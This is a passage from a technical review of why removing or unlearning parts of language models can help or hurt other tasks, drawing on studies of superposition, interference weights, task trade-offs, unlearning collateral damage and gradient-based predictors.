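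Huang and colleagues also show that a small model learns a little from each example of a rare task, but updates for common tasks overwrite this before the next example arrives. A larger model soon learns nearly all the features the common tasks need, so their updates become weaker and the model can make progress on the rare task. The researchers tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting many examples at once, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Between these bursts, small models lost most of what they had learned about the task, while large models kept much more.

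They then trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text, adding two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was addition that wraps around like a clock. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. The comparison task was also harder to learn when its examples came in bursts 100 batches apart, even though the total number of examples was the same.

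The most direct evidence of interference comes from the gradients. Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient for the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in that task. A similarity of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million weights and 0.00 ± 0.02 in the model with a billion. The small model's larger spread is better evidence of interference than its average, since the spread means that ordinary text kept pushing those neurons in different directions. The average isn't itself a sign of harm, because a positive value means that ordinary text pushes the neurons in a direction that helps the task.

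Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that whether a model can learn something new without forgetting depends on how much spare capacity it has. They trained models with 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish. During the Spanish stage, they discouraged forgetting by penalising any change in the models' predictions on text the models had generated themselves. A model that had first seen 20 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English, but in a model that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight, any improvement in one language made the other worse. Developers train some small commercial models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so this trade-off may be common in models built to run cheaply.

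### When a gain has to be paid for

The full model's trade-off between English and Spanish illustrates a general rule. Suppose that training minimises the average error

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … ,

where Lₖ is the error on task k and pₖ is that task's share of the training data. At a true joint optimum, no other setting of the weights gives a lower L. Switching off an attention head has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero, so the ablated model is one of those other settings and its L can't be lower. If the error on task 1 falls by d, the errors on the other tasks, weighted by their shares, must therefore rise by at least p₁d in total. In the two-task example, the error on task A fell by 1 and the error on task B rose by 3.

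Removing a part of a model can improve one task while making others worse by an amount too small to notice. If arithmetic makes up 0.1% of the training text, a rise of only 0.0005 in the average loss on everything else offsets a fall of 0.5 in the arithmetic loss. That would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.005. A researcher who switches off a head, sees arithmetic improve and finds no harm on a few other benchmarks has not shown that the change does no harm elsewhere.

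A model can improve on one training task without getting worse at another only if training stopped short of the joint optimum. Stopping short is probably normal for large models. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the model that went through all four stages and then returned to mathematics did better than the jointly trained model in mathematics, code and question answering, but one point worse in writing. Its average was 66.4, against 65.6 for joint training, so joint training had apparently not found the best balance.

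Lin and colleagues report a larger shortfall. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on equal numbers of mathematics, code, chat and instruction-following examples. Its code score fell from 33.1% to 26.0%, although a quarter of the training examples were code. The score reached 45.3% when they used the same data but combined the updates differently. Compared with ordinary joint training, mathematics and chat also improved slightly, while instruction following fell by 1.3 points. When training leaves this much room for improvement, some ablations may help one task without hurting any other.

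A gain can also seem to have no downside because the test differs from the training data. Training teaches a language model to predict text with as little error as possible, while a benchmark usually counts correct answers to a narrow set of questions. Removing GPT-2 small's copy-suppressing head makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which a test on names alone would miss. For the image classifier, the downside of the edit was that the model no longer reproduced its false labels, which nobody wanted it to do. Both gains would be possible even if training had been perfect.

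The rule is hard to apply to the gains that Nguyen and colleagues found in real models, because all three models had later been trained to follow instructions. No single mix of tasks describes what they learned, and damage from instruction training could explain the gains just as well as compromise could. To test this, researchers could switch off the same heads in the versions from before instruction training. If arithmetic improved only in the later versions, instruction training would be the likely cause. If it improved in both, researchers could then measure the earlier model's error, with and without the heads, on a fresh sample of its original training text. A higher error without the heads would mean that they had been useful for something else, while a lower error would mean that training had not reached the optimum.

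## What does superposition explain?

Superposition could make part of a model harmful, because each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of any others whose directions overlap with its own. Removing one feature might then make the others easier to read. The effect depends on how much the directions overlap and how often the features occur together. A compromise between two tasks can also make part of a model harmful, even if no feature directions overlap.

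### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Most of the features are zero on any given input, and the rest take random values between 0 and 1. For a list x, the network computes

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here h is the compressed version, and each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of trained constants. Without the ReLU, the best such network represents only the most important features, each in a direction at right angles to the others.

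With the ReLU, the number of features the network represents depends on how sparse they are, meaning how rarely they are active. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it represented two of them and ignored the other three. When each was active 5% of the time and all mattered equally, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

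The inner product of two directions of length one measures their overlap. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. In a regular pentagon, it is 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, its two neighbours therefore have readings of 0.31 and the other two −0.81, although all four should be zero. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, and a slightly negative b does the same for small positive ones.

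This filtering works well when one feature is active at a time. When several are active, their errors can add up and distort genuine readings. But sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so the network gains more by representing extra features than it loses to interference.

### Removing one of two overlapping features

Suppose that two features have directions v₁ and v₂, both of length one, with an inner product of 0.3. If the features have values x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂. The model reads feature 1 by taking the inner product of h with v₁:

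h·v₁ = x₁ + 0.3x₂.

The second term is interference from feature 2. Projecting out v₂ leaves x₁(v₁ − 0.3v₂). The reading of feature 1 becomes

x₁(1 − 0.3²) = 0.91x₁.

Projecting out v₂ removes the interference, but it also removes 9% of the signal, because v₁ lies partly along v₂. The projection doesn't change the next layer, so the signal stays weaker unless that layer is retrained to multiply the reading by 1/0.91.

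The table shows the effect when active features have a value of 1 and a threshold sets any reading of 0.3 or less to zero.

| Active features | Reading of feature 1, before | Reading after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Only feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1.30 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |

Projection improves the reading only when both features are active. Let q be the chance that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is. On inputs with feature 1, the average squared error is 0.09q before the removal and 0.0081 after it, so the removal pays if q is greater than 0.09. For an overlap of c, the two errors are c²q and c⁴, and the removal pays if

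q > c².

If the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, q is 0.01 and the removal makes the average error nine times as large. Even if q were 0.2, the error would fall by only 0.0099 on inputs with feature 1. Those inputs are 1% of the total, so the average error over all inputs would fall by about 0.0001.

Features can occur together far more often in a benchmark than in ordinary text. Every mathematics problem in Thai activates whatever signal marks text as Thai, so q is 1 for those problems and removing the signal could cut the squared error by 91%. The language experiments are therefore a favourable case for superposition, although a shift towards English could explain many of their gains.

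### How much overlap do real models have?

An overlap of 0.3 is large for a real language model. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use a geometric limit on how close to perpendicular many directions can be. If a model has far more features than its width m, the typical overlap is at least about √(1/m). They measured overlaps in the output matrices of four model families, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, and found a mean squared overlap of roughly 1/m, as the theory predicts.

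In a model with a width of 2,048, two features would typically overlap by 0.022. Removing one feature would then leave 99.95% of another's signal, but it would remove an error of at most 0.022. If 50 other features were active and their errors were equally likely to be positive or negative, the total error would typically be √50 × 0.022, or 0.156. Removing one of the 50 would reduce it to 0.155, and removing 25 would reduce it to 0.110. A noticeable gain would therefore require removing many features that are active on the test questions. However, some pairs of features may overlap much more than average. An output matrix may also be a poor guide to the features in the middle layers, because it has one direction per token.

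The same study found that error, excluding the part that doesn't depend on model size, falls almost in inverse proportion to width. The researchers argue that interference causes much of this relationship. If they are right, and interference also causes side benefits, the same kind of removal should help narrow models more than wide ones.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried reducing the overlap directly. They inserted a sparse autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of just 20 features from a dictionary of 65,536. The researchers penalised overlap between the dictionary's directions, then trained the rest of the model on mathematics problems to work with the autoencoder.

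Less overlap made edits more precise. When the researchers swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the overlap penalty. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, didn't change significantly. If overlap had been harming the model's mathematics much, accuracy should have risen. This evidence is limited because the researchers changed only one layer, and the autoencoder allowed only 20 features at a time, which may already have kept interference low in both versions.

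### Interference weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features. A virtual weight is the strength of the connection from one feature to another through the matrices between them. In the two-feature example, each feature connects to its own reading with a virtual weight of 1 and to the other's reading with a virtual weight of 0.3. The weight of 0.3 serves no purpose and exists only because the two features' directions overlap.

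*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two ways to define interference weights. One compares each virtual weight with its value in an ideal model without superposition and counts the difference as interference. The other deletes the weight and counts it as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points. The useful weights agreed between the two networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complicated version, which represented 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights were similar in size, so ignoring the small weights would not separate the two kinds. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

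### Helpful and harmful connections in a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million weights, trained on ordinary text and code. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then worked out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave 331 million virtual weights.

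The largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the outputs is the one to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E" because the other paths strongly suppress "utions" and all give "E" a fairly high score.

The researchers then took a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, deleted them one at a time, and measured the change in loss over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful. The share that is reliably harmful must be smaller, because many measured effects are too close to zero for their sign to be certain.

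The harm is also small. The helpful weights in the sample reduced the loss by a total of 0.000144 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms), and the harmful ones increased it by 0.0000112, about a thirteenth as much. Each harmful weight added less than four billionths of a nat on average, in a model whose loss is 3.38.

These effects might still matter across the whole model. If the sample is representative and the effects add up, all the harmful weights together raise the loss by about 0.48 nats per token. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation gives all the weights a net benefit of 5.7 nats, while the model improves on random guessing by only 4.9. It probably overstates the harm, since chance will make some useless weights look slightly harmful.

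Some of this harm may have nothing to do with superposition. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

### Why a large weight may not matter

The size of a virtual weight doesn't show how much the connection is used. For a connection of size w to an output token, Turner and colleagues estimate its effect on the model's predictions as

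½w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives the token. Suppose the source is fully active, so s is 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effect of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effect of 0.02, which is 10,000 times as large. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is of the first kind. Its effect is about a thousandth of that of the most influential connections from "IN".

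Large weights aren't always misleading. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, and these connections are helpful.

Measuring a connection's effect is better than measuring its size, but it still doesn't show whether the connection helps or harms the model. Connections with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful, and only those with the very largest effects were all helpful. The most influential helpful connection of each type had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Deleting the 45% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by just 0.0001 nats, and deleting 70% raised it by 0.01. Most of these connections were dispensable, but removing them in this order didn't improve the model.

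### Filtering out the harmful weights

Deleting harmful weights as a group can improve a toy model. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network with 128 features and 16 dimensions and trained a score for each of its 16,384 virtual weights. At each step, their method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k weights with the highest scores, shrinks the others towards zero, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because k keeps changing, the training produces a ranking of all the weights, and each smaller set fits inside the next larger one like a Russian doll.

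Unlike one-at-a-time deletion, this method accounts for how weights affect one another. It handled the interference better than other ranking methods did. When the researchers deleted the weights it ranked lowest, the loss fell below that of the intact network.

The toy network was easy to improve. Arora and colleagues had frozen the matrix that compresses the features, so training could not rearrange the directions to reduce interference. Training could adjust only 2,176 numbers, while the filter could switch each of 16,384 connections on or off. A filter with that much more freedom can easily find improvements that training could not.

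The same difference limits what superposition can explain in a real model. At a joint optimum, any change to the weights that improves one task makes another worse. This rule doesn't cover deleting a single virtual weight, because no setting of the weights can produce that change alone. The two-feature model, for example, stores v₁ and v₂ rather than the 0.3 between them, and changing either direction also changes other readings. A perfectly trained model can therefore contain connections that only hurt its performance.

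The rule applies to switching off a whole attention head and to projecting out a direction at every layer, since the latter has the same effect as removing that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. However much interference a model contains, a gain with no offsetting loss from either edit needs some other explanation, such as incomplete training.

### When overlap helps

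Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference, described so far as an error to filter out, can also strengthen the signal when features tend to occur together. They trained networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often share a passage, and the networks gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped recover "Christmas".

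The network needed this help to recover some words. It could hardly recover "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", it recovered the word better with the rest of the passage present. Words such as the band members' surnames increased the network's output for "Beatles", and a threshold usually prevented a false detection when those words appeared without "Beatles".

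Prieto and colleagues didn't remove any related words from their networks, but changing the two-feature example shows what would probably happen if they had. Suppose feature 1 has a shorter direction and contributes only 0.7 to its own reading. Feature 2 usually accompanies it and contributes the other 0.3, which brings the reading to the correct value of 1. Projecting out feature 2 removes its 0.3 and another 0.09 of feature 1's own signal, so the reading falls to 0.61. The removal creates a large error here, even though the inner product is 0.3 in both versions of the example.

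Removing a skill should therefore tend to hurt related skills. The models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical tokens did slightly worse in biology. This fits the prediction, but losing facts that both subjects use would explain it equally well. Constructive overlap was more common in networks with limited capacity and in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also commonly used to train language models.

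Elhage and colleagues had already found that the arrangement of directions depends on which features occur together. Their networks represented correlated features at right angles where there was room, and otherwise close together so that they reinforced each other. Features that never occurred together were more likely to interfere. Training thus tends to produce harmful overlaps between features that rarely occur together, so the overlaps seldom matter.

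Reduced interference is therefore most likely to help on inputs that combine things that appeared separately in the training data. If the directions for "cat" and "contract law" overlap, the interference would cause errors on questions about a legal dispute over a cat, and few benchmarks contain many such questions. Small input changes designed to cause errors exploit combinations that ordinary data lacks, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes as superposition developed.

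### Telling interference from compromise

A side benefit alone is not evidence of superposition. Nguyen and colleagues proved that training can produce a harmful head in a two-task model where no directions overlap, because each feature has a separate input.

Scattered interference is also an unlikely cause of some gains because they are so large. Switching off at most three heads eliminated 44% of SmolLM3's arithmetic errors. Small, unrelated overlaps could produce this gain only if those few heads wrote many interfering features into the residual stream on arithmetic problems, and if the interference tended to push the answer in the same wrong direction. It seems more likely that a head systematically favours a different kind of answer.

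In a compromise, a connection that hurts one task helps another, while an interference weight like the one from "IN" to "utions" helps no task. To tell which explains a beneficial ablation, researchers could break the removed part into connections between features and measure how deleting each one affects each task. If the connections that hurt arithmetic help with, say, conversation, the gain comes from a compromise. If they help with nothing, interference is a better explanation, though damage from later training could also leave useless connections.

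If interference causes the gain, projecting out a feature should help most when its direction overlaps strongly with one the task needs and both features are active on the test questions. Researchers could test this by comparing features that are equally active on those questions but overlap with the needed direction by different amounts. If the gain instead comes from a compromise between tasks, there is no reason to expect it to grow with the overlap.

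## Can side benefits be predicted before the removal?

A full prediction of a removal's effects would cover which other tasks will change, by how much, and whether they will get better or worse. If a developer plans to remove French from a model, a method might correctly predict that Spanish scores will change by about ten points and arithmetic scores by less than one, without predicting whether Spanish scores will rise or fall. Most researchers making such predictions study unlearning, where they expect harm, so they tend to estimate the size of a change and assume it will be for the worse.

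### Distance from the forgotten text

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tried to forecast the damage from the text alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten sets of 50 passages from each. They made two models unlearn each of the 100 sets, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of unwanted tokens.

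The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions after gradient ascent. The questions measure the damage at three distances: on the forgotten passages (L1), on other passages about the same subject (L2), and on passages about other subjects (L3).

| Distance | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| L2 | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
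| L3 | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Average damage faded with distance for every combination of model and method, though NPO and UNDIAL did far less of it.

To forecast the damage, the researchers computed 80 features of the texts before any unlearning, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary, and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (vectors that summarise meaning). They trained regression models to predict

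ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the other text) / log(perplexity ratio on the forgotten text).

If unlearning doubles perplexity on the forgotten text and raises it by 19% on another text, ρ is 0.25. A negative ρ would mean the other text became easier to predict.

In the first test, Su and colleagues trained the regression model with one of nine subjects left out, predicted the damage from forgetting that subject, and repeated this for each of the nine. In the second, they made the same prediction for a tenth subject that they had held out entirely. They tried three kinds of regression model. The table shows results for whichever did best in the first test, because a developer would have to choose before seeing results on a new subject. R² is the share of the variation that the forecast explains.

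| Model | Unlearning method | R², first test | R², tenth subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

These are useful forecasts of which texts will be damaged and by how much. The strongest signal was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, with less damage when they were further apart. It is less clear how well the method ranks the risks, because the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across the two models, but 0.59 for Llama in what appears to be the same test.

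The method is unlikely to predict a gain. Perplexity fell slightly on a small fraction of passages, mostly distant ones, but the forecasts of ρ on the tenth subject were typically off by 0.07 to 0.10, which would be too large an error to pick out such small improvements. Distance also gives no reason to expect damage to turn into improvement, because it predicts damage that shrinks towards zero as the texts get further apart.

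### Six models with different degrees of separation

Texts that are close in meaning also share vocabulary and style, so *PREUNLEARN* can't show that shared structure inside the model causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model. They trained six models of 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, making biology progressively more separate from other subjects across the six.

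In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training on biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved units to zero so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights. One model was trained without this treatment, and the others received it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. By three measures of overlap between activations, biology became more separate with longer treatment, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

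The researchers then used three methods to make every model unlearn biology. They compared how much error had risen on other subjects once error on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Cost to other subjects, least ÷ most separated |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Gradient ascent, with most weight on tokens the model predicts confidently | about 4 |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology text in random directions | about 4 |
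| WDR | Trains on other subjects while moving the weights far from their starting values | about 1.3 |

This is causal evidence because the researchers set the degree of separation themselves and kept the unlearning methods and text the same. In earlier studies, the text or the method varied, so the more entangled text might have been harder to forget for some other reason. With WGA, the models also fell into the same two groups by damage as by separation, which fits the explanation well.

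The evidence isn't conclusive. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. One obvious candidate is how concentrated the biology knowledge was, since the procedure pushed it into a few units. The researchers also trained only one model at each level. With RMU, the much less separated 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones, and with WDR the differences were within the margin of error.

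The more separately a model stores two subjects, the less removing one should help or harm the other. If they shared no weights or directions, removing one couldn't reduce interference with the other. But they could still push the model toward different final answers, as memory heads and context heads do.

### Why overlap doesn't give a direction

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measure the overlap between a hazardous capability and a model's general abilities. They find the directions that best distinguish activations on hazardous questions from those on matched harmless ones, and a separate set of directions from text that represents general abilities. The overlap is

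Ω = average of cos²θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if the general directions contain all the hazardous ones. For knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in three models, Ω was between about 0.19 and 0.32.

Das and Roy call this partial separation, but the overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, any subspace overlaps with 16 random directions by only 0.004 on average.

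The unlearning method LOCUS changes a small share of the weights and avoids the directions that general abilities use. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered average accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9% while preserving 95.8% of the general score. Gradient ascent preserved 87.4% with similar forgetting. Avoiding the shared directions probably accounts for little of this advantage. In a comparison at about 43% accuracy on hazardous questions, doing so raised the preserved share only from 94.8% to 95.7%. Allowing the edit to change 5% of the weights instead of 1% lowered that share from 96.1% to 91.8% and increased forgetting by 2.4 points.

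Ω can't predict whether general abilities will improve, because squaring the cosines discards their sign. LOCUS also rules out some possible gains. Its last stage removes from each update any movement along the directions that most affect general performance, which blocks helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

A theorem about image generators has the same limitation. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) define κ as the share of a concept's region of activation space that overlaps with other concepts' regions. They prove, under some assumptions, that thoroughly erasing the concept must shift the activations for other concepts by an amount proportional to κ. The prediction held for STEREO, the most aggressive method they highlight. Its score for preserving related concepts was 32 after it erased castles (κ = 0.27) and 1.8 after it erased dogs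 (κ = 0.89). But the theorem concerns only the size of the shift, so a shift that improved pictures of another concept would also count as damage.

### When the direction depends on the method

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, predict which supposedly forgotten facts a model will still recall. They built one graph of Harry Potter characters, places and objects and another of US senators, linking entities that appear together in the source texts. A question's entanglement score is

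Σ f(n) × 0.85^h(n),

where f(n) is the number of times the question mentions entity n, and h(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry once and a character two links away once scores 1 + 0.85², or 1.72.

In four intact models, higher scores correlated with better recall (0.39 to 0.51). The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after the researchers trained the models to give generic answers. After gradient ascent with a penalty to protect other text, they became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others on the list to be forgotten, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

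They also rewrote questions to change their scores, mainly by naming more or fewer connected entities. Raising a low score increased recall from 11% to 69% in the models trained on generic answers, but lowered it from 13% to 4% in the models trained with gradient ascent. They treat this as causal evidence, but naming a character or a bill also gives the model a clue. The reversal after gradient ascent is also hard to reconcile with their figures. Before any rewriting, those models answered 37% of the high-scoring questions correctly and only 13% of the low-scoring ones, so higher scores went with better recall.

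Shah and colleagues used the scores, the unlearning method, the model's size and the question's style to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Their predictions reached an AUC of up to 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probably overstates how well they can predict leaks, because a third of the cases came from intact models and the predictor's inputs identified them.

The study is about the removed knowledge, so it can't be used to predict a gain on another task. But if the reversal is real, a predictor of side effects will also need to account for how the removal works.

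### The gradient gives a direction

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use a forecast that does have a sign. One step of gradient ascent changes the weights from θ to θ + ηg_F, where g_F is the gradient of the error on the material to forget and η is the size of the step. If g_D is the gradient of the error on some other task D, the error on D changes by about

η g_F·g_D.

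A positive product predicts harm to D, and a negative one predicts a gain. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a training step on the material to keep, which also helps the model forget when the product is negative.

In the earlier example of two conflicting tasks, the error on task A is w₀² and the error on task B is (w₀ − 2)², apart from terms that don't involve w₀. Training settles at w₀ = 1, where the gradients are 2 and −2 and their product is −4. A step with η = 0.05 to unlearn A moves w₀ to 1.1. The forecast change in B's error is 0.05 × (−4), or −0.2, and the true change is 0.9² − 1, or −0.19.

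The same thing should happen at any joint optimum, where the weighted gradients cancel: p_F g_F + p_R g_R = 0. Here p_F is the forgotten material's share of the training data and p_R is the share of everything else. It follows that g_F·g_R equals −(p_F/p_R)|g_F|², which is never positive. A tiny amount of unlearning should therefore leave average performance on the rest of the training material unchanged or slightly better. Real unlearning takes much larger steps, and curvature can then turn the improvement into harm. In the example, B's error exceeds its starting value once w₀ passes 3.

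Kim and colleagues taught a model facts about invented authors, made it unlearn some of those facts by gradient ascent, and tracked the average probability it gave to correct answers about real authors.

| Steps of unlearning | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only facts the model had learned | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Also facts it had never learned | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

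The early rise in the first row could be a side benefit, or the repair of damage from learning about the invented authors, but it wasn't predicted. The main gradient analysis covers the invented authors but not the real ones, so it doesn't show whether the product was negative before the rise. The analysis did explain why adding never-learned facts to the request did more damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep. The gradients from the never-learned facts overlapped much more with those from the facts to be kept.

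A similar forecast works for switching off a component, which sets its weights to zero. The error on D should change by about −Σ(∂L/∂θⱼ)θⱼ, summed over the component's weights. Deleting the head that carries w₀ should therefore change A's error by −2 and B's by +2. The true changes are −1 and +3, so the forecast gets only the signs right. *Benchmark Profiling* used the same products to choose which weights to delete, but took their absolute values, which removed the information about whether each deletion would raise or lower the error.

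### How well gradients work in practice

The best evidence for gradients as predictors comes from edits to facts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, changed facts in language models, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, and checked whether related answers, such as the language he speaks, changed to match. The cosine similarity between two facts' gradients correlated with how well the change spread, with a correlation as high as 0.85. But it did not correlate significantly with what happened to facts that should have stayed the same. Side effects on other tasks look more like this second case.

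High gradient similarity also doesn't guarantee a correct change. After an edit that changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) notes more generally that closely linked facts tend to change together, which helps if both should change in the same way and causes conflict if they shouldn't.

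Unlearning studies support using gradients mainly to predict harm. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), networks that had not yet begun to generalise well had gradient similarities of 0.990 and 0.999 between examples to forget and examples to keep, so almost any step that harmed performance on one set would harm it on the other. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) found that gradient ascent did more damage with sets of examples chosen to lie along the directions that most affect a model's predictions than with random sets.

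### Finding a skill doesn't predict the effect of changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether one can predict an edit's effects from where a model stores the relevant knowledge, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. To locate a fact such as "Paris is located in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back. They then used the editing method ROME to replace the fact with a false one by changing a single MLP layer.

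The edits were no more successful in layers where the fact seemed to be stored. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between edit success and how strongly the fact seemed to be stored there was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

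These figures slightly overstate the result, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the fact's location to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success. Restoring a fact's activations shows where information about it passes through the model, but the effects of changing a weight also depend on everything else that uses that weight.

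Side effects between two capabilities may not be equally strong in both directions either. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) strengthened neurons in GPT-2 models instead of removing them. Multiplying the output of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered performance on poetry by 8 to 12 points, but strengthening poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. The researchers explain that a change in layer 8 affects every later layer, while the arithmetic is already done by layer 21.

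The asymmetry between arithmetic and poetry may not be real. Before any removal, the model gave correct arithmetic answers a probability of only 0.003 to 0.026, so removing the poetry neurons could barely lower it. If the asymmetry is real, a measure such as gradient similarity can't capture it, because the similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that strengthening a task's own neurons helped most where the model had been least confident, with a rank correlation of −0.762 across 12 tasks. This is partly because they measure improvement as a percentage of the starting probability, so an increase of 0.01 is a 100% improvement from 0.01 but only a 2% improvement from 0.50. The intact model's error rate only weakly predicts the gain from switching off heads, with a rank correlation of about 0.27 across the twelve results of Nguyen and colleagues.

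### Comparing the predictors

The table compares six candidates. Some of the evidence comes from further training rather than removal.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Which tasks will change and, for small steps, in which direction | Correlation of up to 0.85 for related facts, but none significant for facts that should stay the same (Qin and colleagues); only −0.19 with damage to mathematics from training on chat (Lin and colleagues) |
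| Shared active units | Where later training will harm an earlier skill, but not whether a removal will help | Undoing changes to 1.3% of units chosen this way recovered 20.4% of a loss in mathematics (Ding and colleagues) |
| Edit direction | Whether a change opposes what a task needs | Adding it to shared activity recovered no more of the loss (Ding and colleagues); a related measure, reversal of earlier changes to token probabilities, had a correlation of 0.40 with damage (Lin and colleagues) |
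| Activation along low-curvature components | How much a task will lose when those components go | Memorised text activated them about 1.6 times as strongly as questions with a supplied source, and suffered far more (Merullo and colleagues) |
| Similarity of task-layer vectors | Which layers will help or hurt a task, from results on similar tasks | Related tasks had similar vectors, but the main test chose a layer separately for each task (Liu and colleagues) |
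| Direct trial on a sample | Direction and approximate size for the task tested | All twelve scores rose on fresh questions, eight by more than two standard errors (Nguyen and colleagues) |

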